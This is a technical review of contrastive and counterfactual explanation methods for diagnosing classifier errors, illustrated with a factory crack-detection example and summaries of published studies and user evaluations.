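The contrast and a search for the smallest alteration can give different answers for the same photograph. Suppose that removing the bright edge means repainting 400 pixels, while making the fork three times as long means repainting only 60 and triples what it adds to "crack". "Crack" would then score 10 and "scratch" 9. The search would lengthen the fork, even though the fork never supported "scratch", but the contrast would still point to the bright edge.

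### Failures beside matched successes

The simplest contrastive display needs only the cases, their actual classes and the model's predictions. The damage-type classifier labelled 8 of the 100 cracks as scratches and 92 correctly. The factory could place each of the 8 beside a correctly labelled crack on the same type of part, photographed by the same camera in the same light. Any remaining difference might explain the error. But if the factory matches photographs by camera, it can't use the display to detect a faulty camera. Most of the 8 misclassified cracks may also share a feature by coincidence, as with small slices.

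Battogtokh and colleagues built SemLa, a similar display for text classifiers. It shows a text beside the closest example with the same label and an example with a different label, and draws links between related words. It can also compare any two groups of texts and list the words more common in one of them.

In one case study, a classifier that sorted bank customers' questions into 77 classes often confused requests for a spare card with questions about topping up by card. SemLa linked the word "card" in the two kinds of text, and Battogtokh and colleagues concluded that this word had caused the errors. That is plausible, but rewording the misclassified requests without "card" and rerunning the classifier would test it more directly.

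### Describing the difference in words

With thousands of images, nobody can compare every failure with every success. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, present VisDiff, which automates the comparison. To compare failures with successes, it would work like this:

1. Sample 20 images from each set, write a caption for each, and ask a language model for ten differences. Do this three times with different samples.
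2. Use CLIP to score how well every image in both sets matches each proposed description.
3. Discard descriptions whose scores do not differ significantly between the sets, and rank the others by AUROC, here the chance that a random failure matches the description better than a random success does.

Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on pairs of image sets with known differences, giving half marks for partly correct descriptions. On the 50 hardest pairs, the top description scored 0.61 on average, and the best of the top five scored 0.80. Without the ranking step, these scores fell to 0.54 and 0.68.

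They also used VisDiff to compare correctly classified ImageNet photographs with ones that two networks had both misclassified. One of the top descriptions of the failures was "people interacting with objects". To check this, they used a separate detector to find people and measured accuracy in classes that had roughly equal numbers of photographs with and without people. One network was right on 67.2% of the photographs with people and 70.0% of those without, and the other on 68.8% and 72.3%.

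The description was therefore correct, but it explains few of the errors. If the first network had done as well on photographs with people as on the others, it would have made only about 8% fewer errors on the photographs with people. People may not be the cause of this gap, since photographs with people may also be more cluttered.

Later methods change how the descriptions are generated. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) replaces the separate captions with a graph that summarises each set, and outperformed VisDiff in five of six comparisons. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) adapts VisDiff to road scenes by comparing cropped images of single objects. With newer models, the top description scored between 0.56 and 0.73, depending on the image collection and whether the proposing model was given images or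 captions.

Rare differences remain hard to find. Truetsch and colleagues mixed images from a third set into both sets and found that accuracy dropped rapidly once the added images made up more than about half of each set. If only a few of the factory's failures involve glare, an automatic description could easily miss it.

These methods can also describe differences that do not exist. Truetsch and colleagues tried a simpler method in which one model is given 100 images from each set and proposes and ranks the differences. After they shuffled the images completely between the two sets, the method still named the original difference in 35% of cases. It had apparently detected two kinds of image without checking whether either kind was more common in one set. The factory could run the same check by shuffling its failures and successes. If the method still gives confident descriptions, the factory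 shouldn't rely on it.

A real difference may also be too weak to be useful. When Truetsch and colleagues compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston, they found supporting evidence for all of the top eight descriptions, but some had an AUROC of only about 0.54, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

### Dividing the margin between two scores

The methods so far compare photographs, so they can't show what the classifier did with the differences. A second approach divides up the margin, which is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two classes:

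M = z_P − z_Q

In the three-concept example, M is 9 − 8 = 1. Most classifiers convert raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. The margin is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a margin of 1 means "scratch" is about 2.7 times as probable as "crack". An analyst who can query the model but not look inside it can therefore cover one region of a photograph at a time and record how the margin changes.

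With access to the internals, the analyst can divide the margin among concepts. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, do this in two steps. They break down the activations in a late layer of the network into ten recurring patterns for each class, and treat these as concepts. Then they calculate each concept's contribution to the margin:

contribution of concept i = u_i × ∫₀¹ (∂M/∂u_i) dα

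Here u_i is the amount of concept i in the image, and α runs from 0, where every concept is absent, to 1, where each has its actual amount. The integral is the average effect of concept i on the margin over this range. If the layers after the concepts only take weighted sums, the contribution is u_i times the difference between the concept's weights for P and Q. The last column of the three-concept table contains values of this kind.

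Visser and colleagues applied the method to a network that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. One concept was important for "beagle" in general but did little to separate the two breeds, because it also supported "foxhound". Another concept favoured "foxhound" and mattered much more to the choice between the two breeds than to "beagle" alone. When the foil was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often, more of the concepts favoured "beagle".

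To test the rankings, Visser and colleagues removed the top two concepts from the activations for 202 pairs of classes, which changed the margin more than removing two random concepts did. For concepts that favour the foil, the contrastive ranking also clearly outperformed a ranking by ordinary importance. They advise caution about the exact sizes of the contributions because rebuilding the activations from ten concepts loses information.

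The experiments took their concepts from images of class P, which could be a problem when explaining errors. For a crack labelled as a scratch, the concepts would come from photographs of scratches. Scratches rarely have forked ends, so the crack's fork might not be among the ten concepts.

### Heatmaps of regions

The same subtraction works for regions of an image. Wang and Wang's 2022 method takes a heatmap for each class and subtracts a weighted average of the other classes' heatmaps from the map for P, with larger weights for more probable classes. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated the main experiments with their own code in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025).

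In one test, they took photographs of birds for which the model gave its second choice a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions that a heatmap marked as supporting a class, blurred everything else, and measured that class's share of the probability given to the top two. With a common type of heatmap called GradCAM, the average shares were:

| Class | Whole photograph | Ordinary heatmap's regions | Contrastive heatmap's regions |
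|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Second choice | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

These numbers closely match the original ones, but the heatmaps had much larger negative areas. Eriksson and colleagues also found a faulty equation and a wrongly reported setting. They consider the good scores unsurprising, because the contrastive map is built from changes in probability and the test measures probability. Most GradCAM maps made no sense on the Vision Transformer, a newer kind of network, though another type of heatmap worked better.

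The method adds little when the model is confident. For photographs where the second choice had a probability below 0.1, keeping the supporting regions left the first choice with a probability of 0.98 with either kind of map. The method is therefore less useful for confident mistakes, which are often the ones developers most want to understand. The actual class may also have little weight in the average, so subtracting only its map would answer the factory's question more directly. Eriksson and colleagues suggest such comparisons for misclassified images as future work.

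A heatmap also can't show how regions relate to each other. *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a teapot and a vase in which the model finds similar parts, such as a handle and a spout. The teapot differs in that its spout is to the right of its handle. The paper's method, CoReX, therefore learns rules about the positions of concepts.

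### The smallest set of concepts that matters

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) looks for minimal sets of concepts instead of giving every concept a number. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that keeps the prediction the same when the method erases all the other concepts. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. In the three-concept example, the bright edge alone is both an abductive and a contrastive explanation.

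The contrastive explanations from Canizales and colleagues don't specify a foil (the class the model could have chosen instead), because a change to any other class counts. Erasing a concept might change the prediction from "scratch" to "stain", which wouldn't explain why the model failed to choose "crack". The search also assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. Canizales and colleagues present evidence for this, but restoring a concept that supports the foil could violate the assumption.

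They tested the method on groups of correctly classified images and groups of images with the same error, such as lakes labelled as pasture. A single image could have hundreds of explanations, but in most groups, ten or fewer covered every image.

Some explanations contained irrelevant concepts. One explanation, for satellite images of water labelled as forest, combined "smoke", "rat" and "duck". This could mean the classifier relies on misleading patterns. But the method translates between the classifier's activations and CLIP's, and Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that this translation may be why explanations are more plausible for some models than for others.

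### From separating two classes to causing an error

Suppose a display shows that a bright edge separates "scratch" from "crack". To conclude that the bright edge caused the error on a particular cracked part, the factory needs three premises:

1. The bright edge raises the model's score for "scratch" more than its score for "crack".
2. Without the bright edge, the model would have chosen "crack".
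3. The edit that tests this removes the bright edge without changing anything else that affects the prediction.

Comparing photographs cannot establish the first premise, for the same reason that an error tree can't separate the effects of dim light and a faulty camera. Dividing the margin gives better evidence because it uses the model's own scores. The tests on 202 class pairs suggest that the resulting rankings are informative on average.

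The second premise can fail even when the first is true. If the bright edge added 2 to a margin of 3, removing it would leave "scratch" ahead by 1. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) masked parts of images given to a model that distinguishes two similar skin tumours, basal cell carcinoma and trichoblastoma. In images of trichoblastoma, masking the 20% of pixels that most favoured it over carcinoma raised the average peak probability of carcinoma from 0.01 to 0.41 and lowered that of trichoblastoma from 0.89 to 0.47. But in images of carcinoma, masking the strongest evidence for carcinoma lowered both probabilities. Removing what separates P from Q may therefore make the image look less like either.

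Their study of two similar dog breeds shows how to check the third premise. Separate explanations of "Alaskan malamute" and "Siberian husky" looked almost the same, with noses, eyes and ears in both. A contrast between the breeds showed that grass and the tops of human heads favoured "malamute". To test this, Herdt and Otero Baguer inserted a person into 60 images that the model had labelled as huskies. Since the person also covered part of each image, they repeated the test with a black patch:

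| Average probability | Original | Person inserted | Black patch inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian husky | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Alaskan malamute | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The black patch did not raise the probability of "malamute", so covering part of the image doesn't explain the increase. But the person came from a photograph that the model had labelled as a malamute, and the cut-out may have included other cues, such as grass. People from several other photographs would have made a better test.

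Also, the experiment shows only that adding a person can push the model towards "malamute". To find out whether people caused actual errors, the researchers would need to remove the people from photographs of huskies that the model had called malamutes. The factory would also need to remove the bright edge from each of its eight mislabelled cracks and, as a control, make an equally large edit elsewhere in the same photographs. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a system that can run many such tests by changing one aspect of an image and measuring the effect on the classifier's score.

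## Counterfactual displays of what would change a prediction

A counterfactual method searches for a small change to the input that produces the prediction the analyst wanted. For one of the 20 damaged parts that Model A missed, it would search for a small change to the photograph that makes Model A flag the part. The analyst doesn't have to suspect a cause first, whereas to test whether a bright edge caused an error, the factory has to suspect the edge, remove it and rerun the classifier.

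Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the standard formulation. They wanted people to be able to understand and contest automated decisions, such as a refused loan, without the lender having to disclose how its model works. Let x be the original input, f the model's output and y′ the desired output. The counterfactual x′ is the solution of

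min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the output is from the target, and d measures how far the altered input is from the original. The weight λ balances the two. The method finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. The calculation is similar to training a model, except that it adjusts the input and keeps the model's parameters fixed.

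### One missed part, two diagnoses

Suppose the factory tries a much simpler classifier that uses only two measurements: the crack's length c in millimetres, and the photograph's brightness b on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags a part when 2c + 3b is at least 5. One damaged part scores 4.5, so the classifier misses it, but either of two changes would flip the prediction:

| | Crack length | Brightness | Score | Prediction |
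|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Sound |
| Brighter photograph | 1.5 | 0.67 | 5.0 | Damaged |
| Longer crack | 1.75 | 0.5 | 5.0 | Damaged |

The classifier would have caught the crack in a brighter photograph, which suggests a lighting fault, so the factory might replace its lamps. It would also have caught a crack only a quarter of a millimetre longer, which suggests that the threshold is too strict.

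The search's answer depends on the distance d. If d adds up the changes, the search returns the change in brightness, because 0.17 is less than 0.25. But if the factory records crack length in centimetres, the change in crack length is only 0.025, so the search returns the longer crack, even though the part and the classifier are the same.

Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the cases from the feature's median:

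d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

Dividing each change by the feature's MAD removes the effect of the unit of measurement, but makes the result depend on how much the feature varies in the data. With a MAD of 0.5 mm for crack length and 0.1 for brightness, lengthening the crack by 0.25 mm gives a distance of 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, and brightening the photograph by 0.17 gives 0.17 / 0.1 = 1.7, so the search lengthens the crack. If the lamps were erratic and brightness had a MAD of 0.4, the distance for brightening would be only 0.42. The search would then brighten the photograph instead, and the same part would get a different diagnosis because brightness varied more across the other photographs.

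Summing absolute changes also tends to produce answers that alter few features, whereas summing squared changes favours small changes to many features. With unscaled squares, the search would return a third answer, with a crack of 1.58 mm and a brightness of 0.62.

The effect can be dramatic with real data. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then asked what would give each student an average prediction. One student had an above-average prediction, so the search had to lower it:

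| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared changes | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared changes, scaled by spread | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a huge change in grades adds little to the unscaled distance. This led to an impossible grade average of −1.6.

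### Altered rows, sliders and nearest opposite cases

The simplest counterfactual display is a table of original and altered values, like the one for the missed part. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes an interactive version from Google that needs only a sample of data and a model that accepts queries. The user edits a value, reruns the model and sees how the score changes. The tool can also plot the score across a feature's range while the other values stay the same, which the paper calls a partial dependence plot.

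Another function finds the nearest opposite case. *counterfactuals* (2023), a software package that reimplements this function, defines that case as the most similar existing one with a different predicted class. For numeric features, the distance is the difference between the two values divided by the feature's standard deviation. For categorical features, the distance for a mismatch is the probability that two random cases share a value. If one camera took 90% of the photographs and another took the rest, that distance would be 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. With five equally common cameras, it would be 0.2.

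The nearest opposite case is always a real example, but it may differ from the original in many ways. It also has a different predicted class, though its actual class may be the same. More than half of the parts that Model A flags are sound, so the nearest flagged neighbour of a missed crack could easily be a false alarm. To learn how detected damage differs from missed damage, the factory should limit the search to correctly flagged parts.

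Wexler and colleagues show why it helps to combine these functions. A network predicted from census data that a person with a capital gain of $3,411 had a low income. Raising the gain to $20,000 flipped the prediction, but the nearest person with a high predicted income had no capital gain. The plot showed that larger gains did not always help, because the network associated small gains with low income, but not zero gains, which 90% of the people had.

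### Summaries over groups of cases

*DECE* (Cheng, Ming and Qu, 2020) presents a tool that creates new cases instead of searching among existing ones. For a single case, the user sets the values with sliders and can lock a feature or restrict its range. Locking the crack length would force the search to change the brightness.

DECE also summarises counterfactuals for subgroups in a table with a row for each subgroup and a column for each feature. Each cell contains a histogram of the original values above a histogram of the counterfactual ones, with Sankey bands showing which values changed into which. Grey bars count the cases for which the search found no counterfactual. To keep the table readable, it lets only one feature change freely at a time, while the others stay within the subgroup's limits.

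In one scenario for the tool, a credit model rated all 56 men in a wealthy subgroup as good risks, along with 29 of the 30 women in a matching one. Every counterfactual that changed the loan size for the men raised it above 10,000 marks, while some of those for the women had loans below 6,000. The women were apparently much closer to being refused, even though the predicted labels for the two groups were almost the same.

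*AdViCE* (Gomez, Holter and colleagues, 2021) puts two groups of cases side by side. The user can choose each group by clicking a confusion matrix, so the factory could compare Model A's misses with its correct detections. Each feature's column shows the distribution for both groups, and curved arrows show which changes would flip the predictions. Hovering over an arrow highlights the other changes in the same counterfactual, which matters when several features have to change together.

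AdViCE divides each feature into bins and repeatedly makes the move that changes the output most. It stops when the prediction flips or the search reaches a limit on the number or size of the changes. The bins therefore serve as the measure of distance. If one bin covered 0.25 mm of crack length, a single step would add 0.5 to the simple classifier's score. If one bin covered 0.1 of brightness, a step would add 0.3, so AdViCE would lengthen the crack.

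In an example about credit applicants, the true and false positives looked almost identical. They differed most clearly in an external risk score, which was between 80 and 82 for more than half of the true positives but fewer than a fifth of the false positives. The arrows add to this comparison by showing which changes would affect the model's prediction.

Both tools work only with tabular data and two classes. AdViCE only needs to query the classifier, but Gomez and colleagues say its display becomes ineffective beyond about 30 features. The DECE prototype also needs gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Gomez and colleagues demonstrate AdViCE with a use case, and Cheng and colleagues demonstrate DECE with three scenarios and interviews with three medical students. Neither evaluation measured whether the tools help people diagnose errors more accurately.

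### Altering a photograph

A photograph doesn't store features such as crack length as separate values. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) point out in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* that applying the formula directly to the pixels produces adversarial noise, which flips the prediction without showing a person anything meaningful. Most methods therefore use a generative model, which has learned to produce realistic images, to keep the altered photograph plausible. The display shows the altered photograph beside the original.

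Many recent methods make counterfactuals with diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into an image in small steps. They add noise to the photograph and then remove it, pushing each step towards the desired class. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME introduced this approach, using the classifier's gradients for guidance. Methods guided this way need access to the classifier's internals.

Changing only the relevant part of an image is hard. *FiRe* notes that restricting edits to fixed regions can fail because the important evidence may move as the image changes. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses gradients to update the editable regions during editing. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) instead guides the edit with a concept bottleneck model, which predicts readable concepts before predicting a class.

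Jeanneret and colleagues developed TIME, which needs only images and the classifier's predictions for them. It uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, and works in four steps:

1. Learn an artificial word that captures what all the images in the data look like.
2. Learn another for each class, using only the images that the classifier assigned to it.
3. Turn the original image into partial noise, guided by the word for its predicted class.
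4. Remove the noise using the word for the desired class, and check whether the prediction has changed.

If the prediction has not changed, TIME tries again with stronger settings. Jeanneret and colleagues report that its results on photographs of faces are similar to those of earlier methods with full access to the classifier. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes another method that only needs to query the classifier. This method learns about the classifier from a single image, while TIME requires a large set of images.

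### Borrowing features from correct predictions

*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) presents a method designed for misclassified images. It changes the grid of features from a late layer of the network rather than generating a picture. A step called saliency partition estimates how much each position in the grid contributes by suppressing the area around it and rerunning the rest of the network. The method then replaces the most influential feature with a similar one from 20 correctly classified images, choosing a replacement that also favours the correct class. It repeats this until the prediction is correct or it has made 100 replacements.

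The reader sees two maps of the original image. One shows the regions that supported the wrong class, and the other shows the regions that became important after the correction. In one example, the network labelled a cactus wren as a roadrunner. The head had supported "roadrunner", while the feet mattered most for "cactus wren".

Zhang and colleagues tested the maps by restoring a blurred image, starting with the most important pixels (insertion), and by blurring a clear image in the same order (deletion). A good map should give a high insertion score and a low deletion score. They compared theirs with 12 other methods:

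| Images and network | Insertion | Best other method | Deletion | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 43.0 | 41.3 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
| Birds, VGG | 34.3 | 39.3 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| Dogs, ResNet-50 | 42.2 | 39.6 | 12.1 | 11.2 |
| Dogs, VGG | 41.6 | 39.0 | 12.1 | 11.1 |

The method was best in five of the eight comparisons. It took 5.2 seconds per explanation, compared with 6.7 to 16.9 for four alternatives. These tests measure whether the regions matter to the network. They don't show whether people understand the error, and there is no altered photograph to inspect.

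### Removing a concept by name

*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) describes in words the change that would flip a prediction. Its method, DeX, uses embeddings that represent images and text in the same space. One model describes the image, and another extracts tags such as "woman" or "driver's license". DeX subtracts each tag, and each combination of two or three, from the image's embedding and reruns the classifier. It then selects up to three different explanations that flip the prediction with high confidence while changing the embedding little.

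Baia and Cavallaro applied DeX to images that a classifier had correctly labelled as private. DeX found at least one explanation for 99% of the images in one collection and 92% in another. According to an image tagger, 75% to 77% of the tags in these explanations were in the images. An older method, CounTEX, flipped every prediction, but often changed more than 50 concepts to do so. At most 35% of its main concepts were in the images.

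DeX's high success rates are partly due to its many attempts, since ten tags give 175 combinations of up to three. When Baia and Cavallaro tried 200 random changes per image, at least one flipped the prediction for 22% of images in the first collection and 46% in the second. Requiring a confidence of 0.7 cut these shares to 3% and 26%, while DeX's success rate remained high, so the named concepts clearly do better than random changes.

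Grouping the explanations also showed that one collection's private images mostly involved nudity or intimacy, while the other's included documents, cars and phones. The factory could group its errors the same way, but only if its classifier used embeddings of this kind. DeX also depends on the tags. The language model left "people" out of the tags for some images of groups, so DeX could not test whether the presence of people affected the prediction.

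### When a small change is only noise

Suppose the factory brightens one missed photograph, sees that Model A now flags it, and orders new lamps. The factory is making four assumptions, any of which could be wrong: that the change was small and realistic, that no other change would have worked equally well, that the editing software altered only the lighting, and that the other misses would respond in the same way.

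The change has to be small, because replacing the whole photograph with one of a different part would also flip the prediction without showing which feature mattered. But the smallest change may be uninformative too. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a face on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious". A faint mixture of unrelated pixel changes could flip the prediction, but a clear change to the mouth would explain it better.

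The best answer to this objection is to change a few meaningful features and check that the flip isn't a quirk of one network. Bender and colleagues trained a copy of each classifier from a different random start and tested whether the altered images flipped its prediction as well. In one experiment, they added a copyright-style tag to photographs of faces so that it coincided with smiling, and the classifier learned to rely on it. They then compared three existing methods with their own, SCE:

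| Method | Flipped the classifier | Of these, also flipped the copy | Errors removed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34% | 56% | 38% |
| DiME | 89% | 12% | 3% |
| FastDiME | 58% | 15% | 8% |
| SCE | 94% | 100% | 70% |

The last column comes from a simulated user who knew about the tag, used the altered images to suggest corrections to the data, and then retrained the classifier. DiME flipped nearly nine in ten predictions, but few of those changes worked on the copy or helped fix the problem. A realistic image can therefore still flip a prediction because of a quirk in the classifier. SCE guards against this by searching with a smoother imitation of the classifier, which has fewer such quirks.

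Bender and colleagues both designed SCE and chose these measures, but SCE did not always score best. On the same task without the tag, 98% of ACE's flips also worked on the copy, compared with 93% of SCE's.

### When the altered input could not exist

A counterfactual search with no limits on feature values may suggest a grade average of −1.6. Limiting each value to the range in the data prevents this, but does not always make the result realistic. In one of the DECE scenarios, a user looks for patients whom a diabetes model would always predict to be healthy. After several refinements, all the remaining counterfactuals have a blood pressure of 0. The data contained such values, probably where measurements were missing, so a range limit would have allowed them.

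A combination of values can also be impossible even when each value is plausible. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats features as independent, so it could change a woman's number of pregnancies without considering her age. Using the nearest real case avoids impossible combinations. Another remedy is FACE, which *Improving Visualization Interpretation Using Counterfactuals* (2021) describes as finding feasible paths from a person's current state to the desired one.

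An unrealistic counterfactual can still reveal a fault. The zeros for blood pressure pointed to missing data. In the AdViCE example, the suggested changes gave some applicants more recent credit inquiries than any applicant the model rated as good. Gomez and colleagues conclude that either the model had learned a distorted profile of a good applicant or the search limits were too loose. Tightening the limits and searching again would be a sensible next step.

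The realism the factory needs therefore depends on what it is trying to learn. The factory can brighten the pixels to learn whether Model A responds to brightness, but it should photograph the part again under better light to predict what new lamps would do, because a real lamp can also reveal detail or cause glare.

### When several changes would work

The part the simple classifier missed has two equally valid counterfactuals, and there is no mathematical reason to call either one the cause, so a display that shows only one can mislead. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual leaving someone's race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant to the decision.

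They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. SCE does this by preventing each new counterfactual from repeating the changes in earlier ones. For a classifier of blond hair, it found that changing the hair colour flipped the prediction, but so did changing features associated with being male or female. The second counterfactual revealed a misleading shortcut that the first alone would not have shown.

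Even with a longer list, the factory needs to compare the part with others to decide whether to replace its lamps or lower its threshold. If most photographs have a brightness of about 0.7, this one is unusually dark and the lamp is a likely cause. If 0.5 is normal, the lighting is probably fine and the classifier will routinely miss cracks of this length. The histograms in DECE and AdViCE show whether the original value was unusual.

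### When the generator changes something else

An image generator may alter more than the analyst intended. TIME learns its word for "damaged" from all the photographs the classifier flagged. If most of these showed brackets, the word could also capture bracket-like features, even if the classifier ignored them. The altered photograph might then have both a darker crack and a differently shaped part, and the analyst couldn't tell from the new prediction which change mattered.

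The factory can check this by undoing one change at a time and rerunning the classifier. It can also pass the photograph through the generator without asking for a different class. If that alone changes the prediction, the generator caused the change. Zhang and colleagues use features from real images, which avoids invented details, but the borrowed features may not belong together.

Tests with known shortcuts provide stronger evidence about a method. Bender and colleagues made artificial images of a square whose brightness correlated with the background's, and the classifier learned to use the background. Retraining with SCE's counterfactuals removed 93% of the errors, while the best of the other methods removed 9%. But on tissue images in which all the malignant samples came from one hospital, SCE removed only 22%. A method that works on a simple artificial shortcut may therefore not work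 on factory photographs.

### From one photograph to all the misses

A counterfactual for one part doesn't explain the other 19 misses. Wachter and colleagues say that large-scale statistics are generally better than individual explanations for finding systematic bias. Summaries like those in DECE and AdViCE partly address this limitation by showing whether the same change flips the prediction in many cases.

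Checking more cases can also reveal a different kind of fault. In a case study by Wexler and colleagues, a researcher examined a model that predicted a number instead of a class. One feature should have mattered, but its partial dependence plot was completely flat for every case the researcher looked at. A flat plot for one case could have been a coincidence, but the plots were all flat because a bug stopped the feature from reaching the model.

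The factory should test its chosen change on sound parts as well as on the defective parts Model A missed. Suppose it brightens all 1,000 photographs, and Model A now flags 12 of the 20 missed parts but also 40 more sound ones. If the model still flags every part it flagged before, recall rises from 0.80 to 0.92, while precision falls from 0.47 to 92 / 222 = 0.41.

For the simple classifier, brightening every photograph by 0.17 would add 0.5 to every score, which would give the same predictions as lowering the threshold from 5 to 4.5. The two fixes would differ only if some photographs were darker than others. Brightening only the dark ones could then catch more damaged parts without raising the scores of sound parts that were already well lit.

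## What people learn from contrastive and counterfactual displays

Suppose the factory's manager sees a photograph of a crack that Model A missed beside a brightened copy that Model A flags. The manager may find this display clear and convincing but still be unable to say what Model A will do with the next photograph. Studies often merge these two kinds of success, and there are at least four outcomes they could measure:

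| Outcome | How the factory could measure it |
|---|---|
| Liking | Ask people to rate a display or choose between two |
| Prediction | Show people new photographs and ask how Model A will label them |
| Fault-finding | Train a classifier with a known fault, such as relying on one camera, and ask people what it relies on |
| Appropriate trust | Show some people a good classifier and others a bad one, and check whether the good one gets more trust |

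A good result on one outcome doesn't guarantee a good result on another. For example, Johnson and colleagues found that descriptions of slices were no more likely to be correct when they fitted more of the images.

Few researchers have tested counterfactuals on people. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of 127 papers on counterfactual methods. Fewer than a third included a user evaluation, and only 7% compared competing methods.

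### Which counterfactuals people like

Most search methods look for the smallest change that flips the prediction. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) tested whether people prefer that change. They showed 20 online workers 20 rejected loan applications, each with two counterfactuals that would have led to approval, and asked which was more acceptable. One was closer to the original by a standard distance, which divides each change by the feature's range. The other was closer when the researchers gave more weight to features they considered hard to change. The workers chose the counterfactual with the smaller standard distance in 63.81% of cases.

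The researchers present this as a poor result for closeness, but random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. They used only pairs on which the two distances disagreed, so the figure doesn't show how often closeness would match people's choices in general. On these pairs, the standard distance predicted choices better than the researchers' own weights did.

Participants' comments suggested why those weights had failed. People disagreed about which changes were hard, and one would rather have moved to a government job than borrowed less. Choudhury and colleagues therefore ran a second study, in which they interviewed 41 people twice. In the first interview, each person chose one counterfactual from each of 25 pairs, and the researchers used these choices to estimate that person's weights. In the second, each person considered 15 new scenarios, choosing between the counterfactual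 favoured by the standard distance and the one favoured by their own weights. People chose the one favoured by their own weights 80.2% of the time.

These results concern the changes people would be willing to make. Effort matters to a loan applicant, who has to carry out the change. A developer testing a factory's crack classifier needs a change that exposes the classifier's error, such as a longer crack, whether or not anyone could make that change in reality. Personal weights may therefore be of little use for finding errors.

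Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested seven standard metrics against people's ratings. Each of the 167 participants rated 12 of 85 counterfactuals, which came from tabular data about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Participants answered five questions about each explanation, including whether it was understandable, plausible and satisfying, and the researchers averaged the answers into a single quality score.

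Across all 85 counterfactuals, six of the seven metrics, including the number of changed features and the distance from the original, had correlations weaker than 0.1 with this score. The seventh metric, called the "trust score", had a correlation of 0.31. It measures how much closer the altered case is to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class.

The correlations between the ratings and the number and size of the changes also differed between the data sets. For mushrooms, several were negative, between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, most were positive, and for heart disease none was significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity.

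That conclusion may be backwards. The answer scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If the scale wasn't reversed, the negative correlations for mushrooms would mean that people preferred larger changes, perhaps because these gave more detail. Either way, no metric worked for all three data sets. But with only 25 to 30 counterfactuals in each, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, so it may have missed weaker relationships.

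### Letting people edit the image

A display can also let people make their own changes. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Interactivity x Explainability* with 24 people, who viewed explanations of a bird classifier for about two minutes each. Some explanations were static. Others let people filter the information, hover over the image to see the names of body parts, or edit the bird. The editable version had menus for six body parts with two options each, so people could create 64 different birds.

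Half of the participants found the editable version overwhelming, but 20 of the 24 found it useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general. In 61 of 72 trials, they changed one part and then undid the change before trying another. This is sensible, because changing a wing and a beak together wouldn't show which one mattered. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend allowing only one edit at a time and limiting the number of options.

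Participants significantly preferred hovering to editing, but their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between versions. The researchers made the explanations by hand, so the study can't show whether people learned how a real classifier behaves. Six people used the edits to correct a misunderstanding of a static explanation, which suggests that editing may have a benefit the ratings did not reflect.

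### What people draw themselves

Delaney and colleagues had 42 computer science students create counterfactuals instead of judging them. The students saw 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified, along with the wrong and correct labels, and edited each image to help the program label it correctly. The researchers asked half of the students to make the smallest possible changes. Four algorithms, including the one from Wachter and colleagues, produced counterfactuals for the same digits.

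The students made larger changes than three of the algorithms. Asking them for the smallest possible changes made their edits smaller, but still larger than those of the three algorithms. In a pilot with five people and 30 quick sketches, the network had labelled a sketch of a helicopter as a mushroom. People added rotor blades, while three of the algorithms changed a few pixels almost invisibly and the fourth found no answer.

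The network was also more confident about people's edits. For the digits, it gave them an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for the best algorithm's edits.

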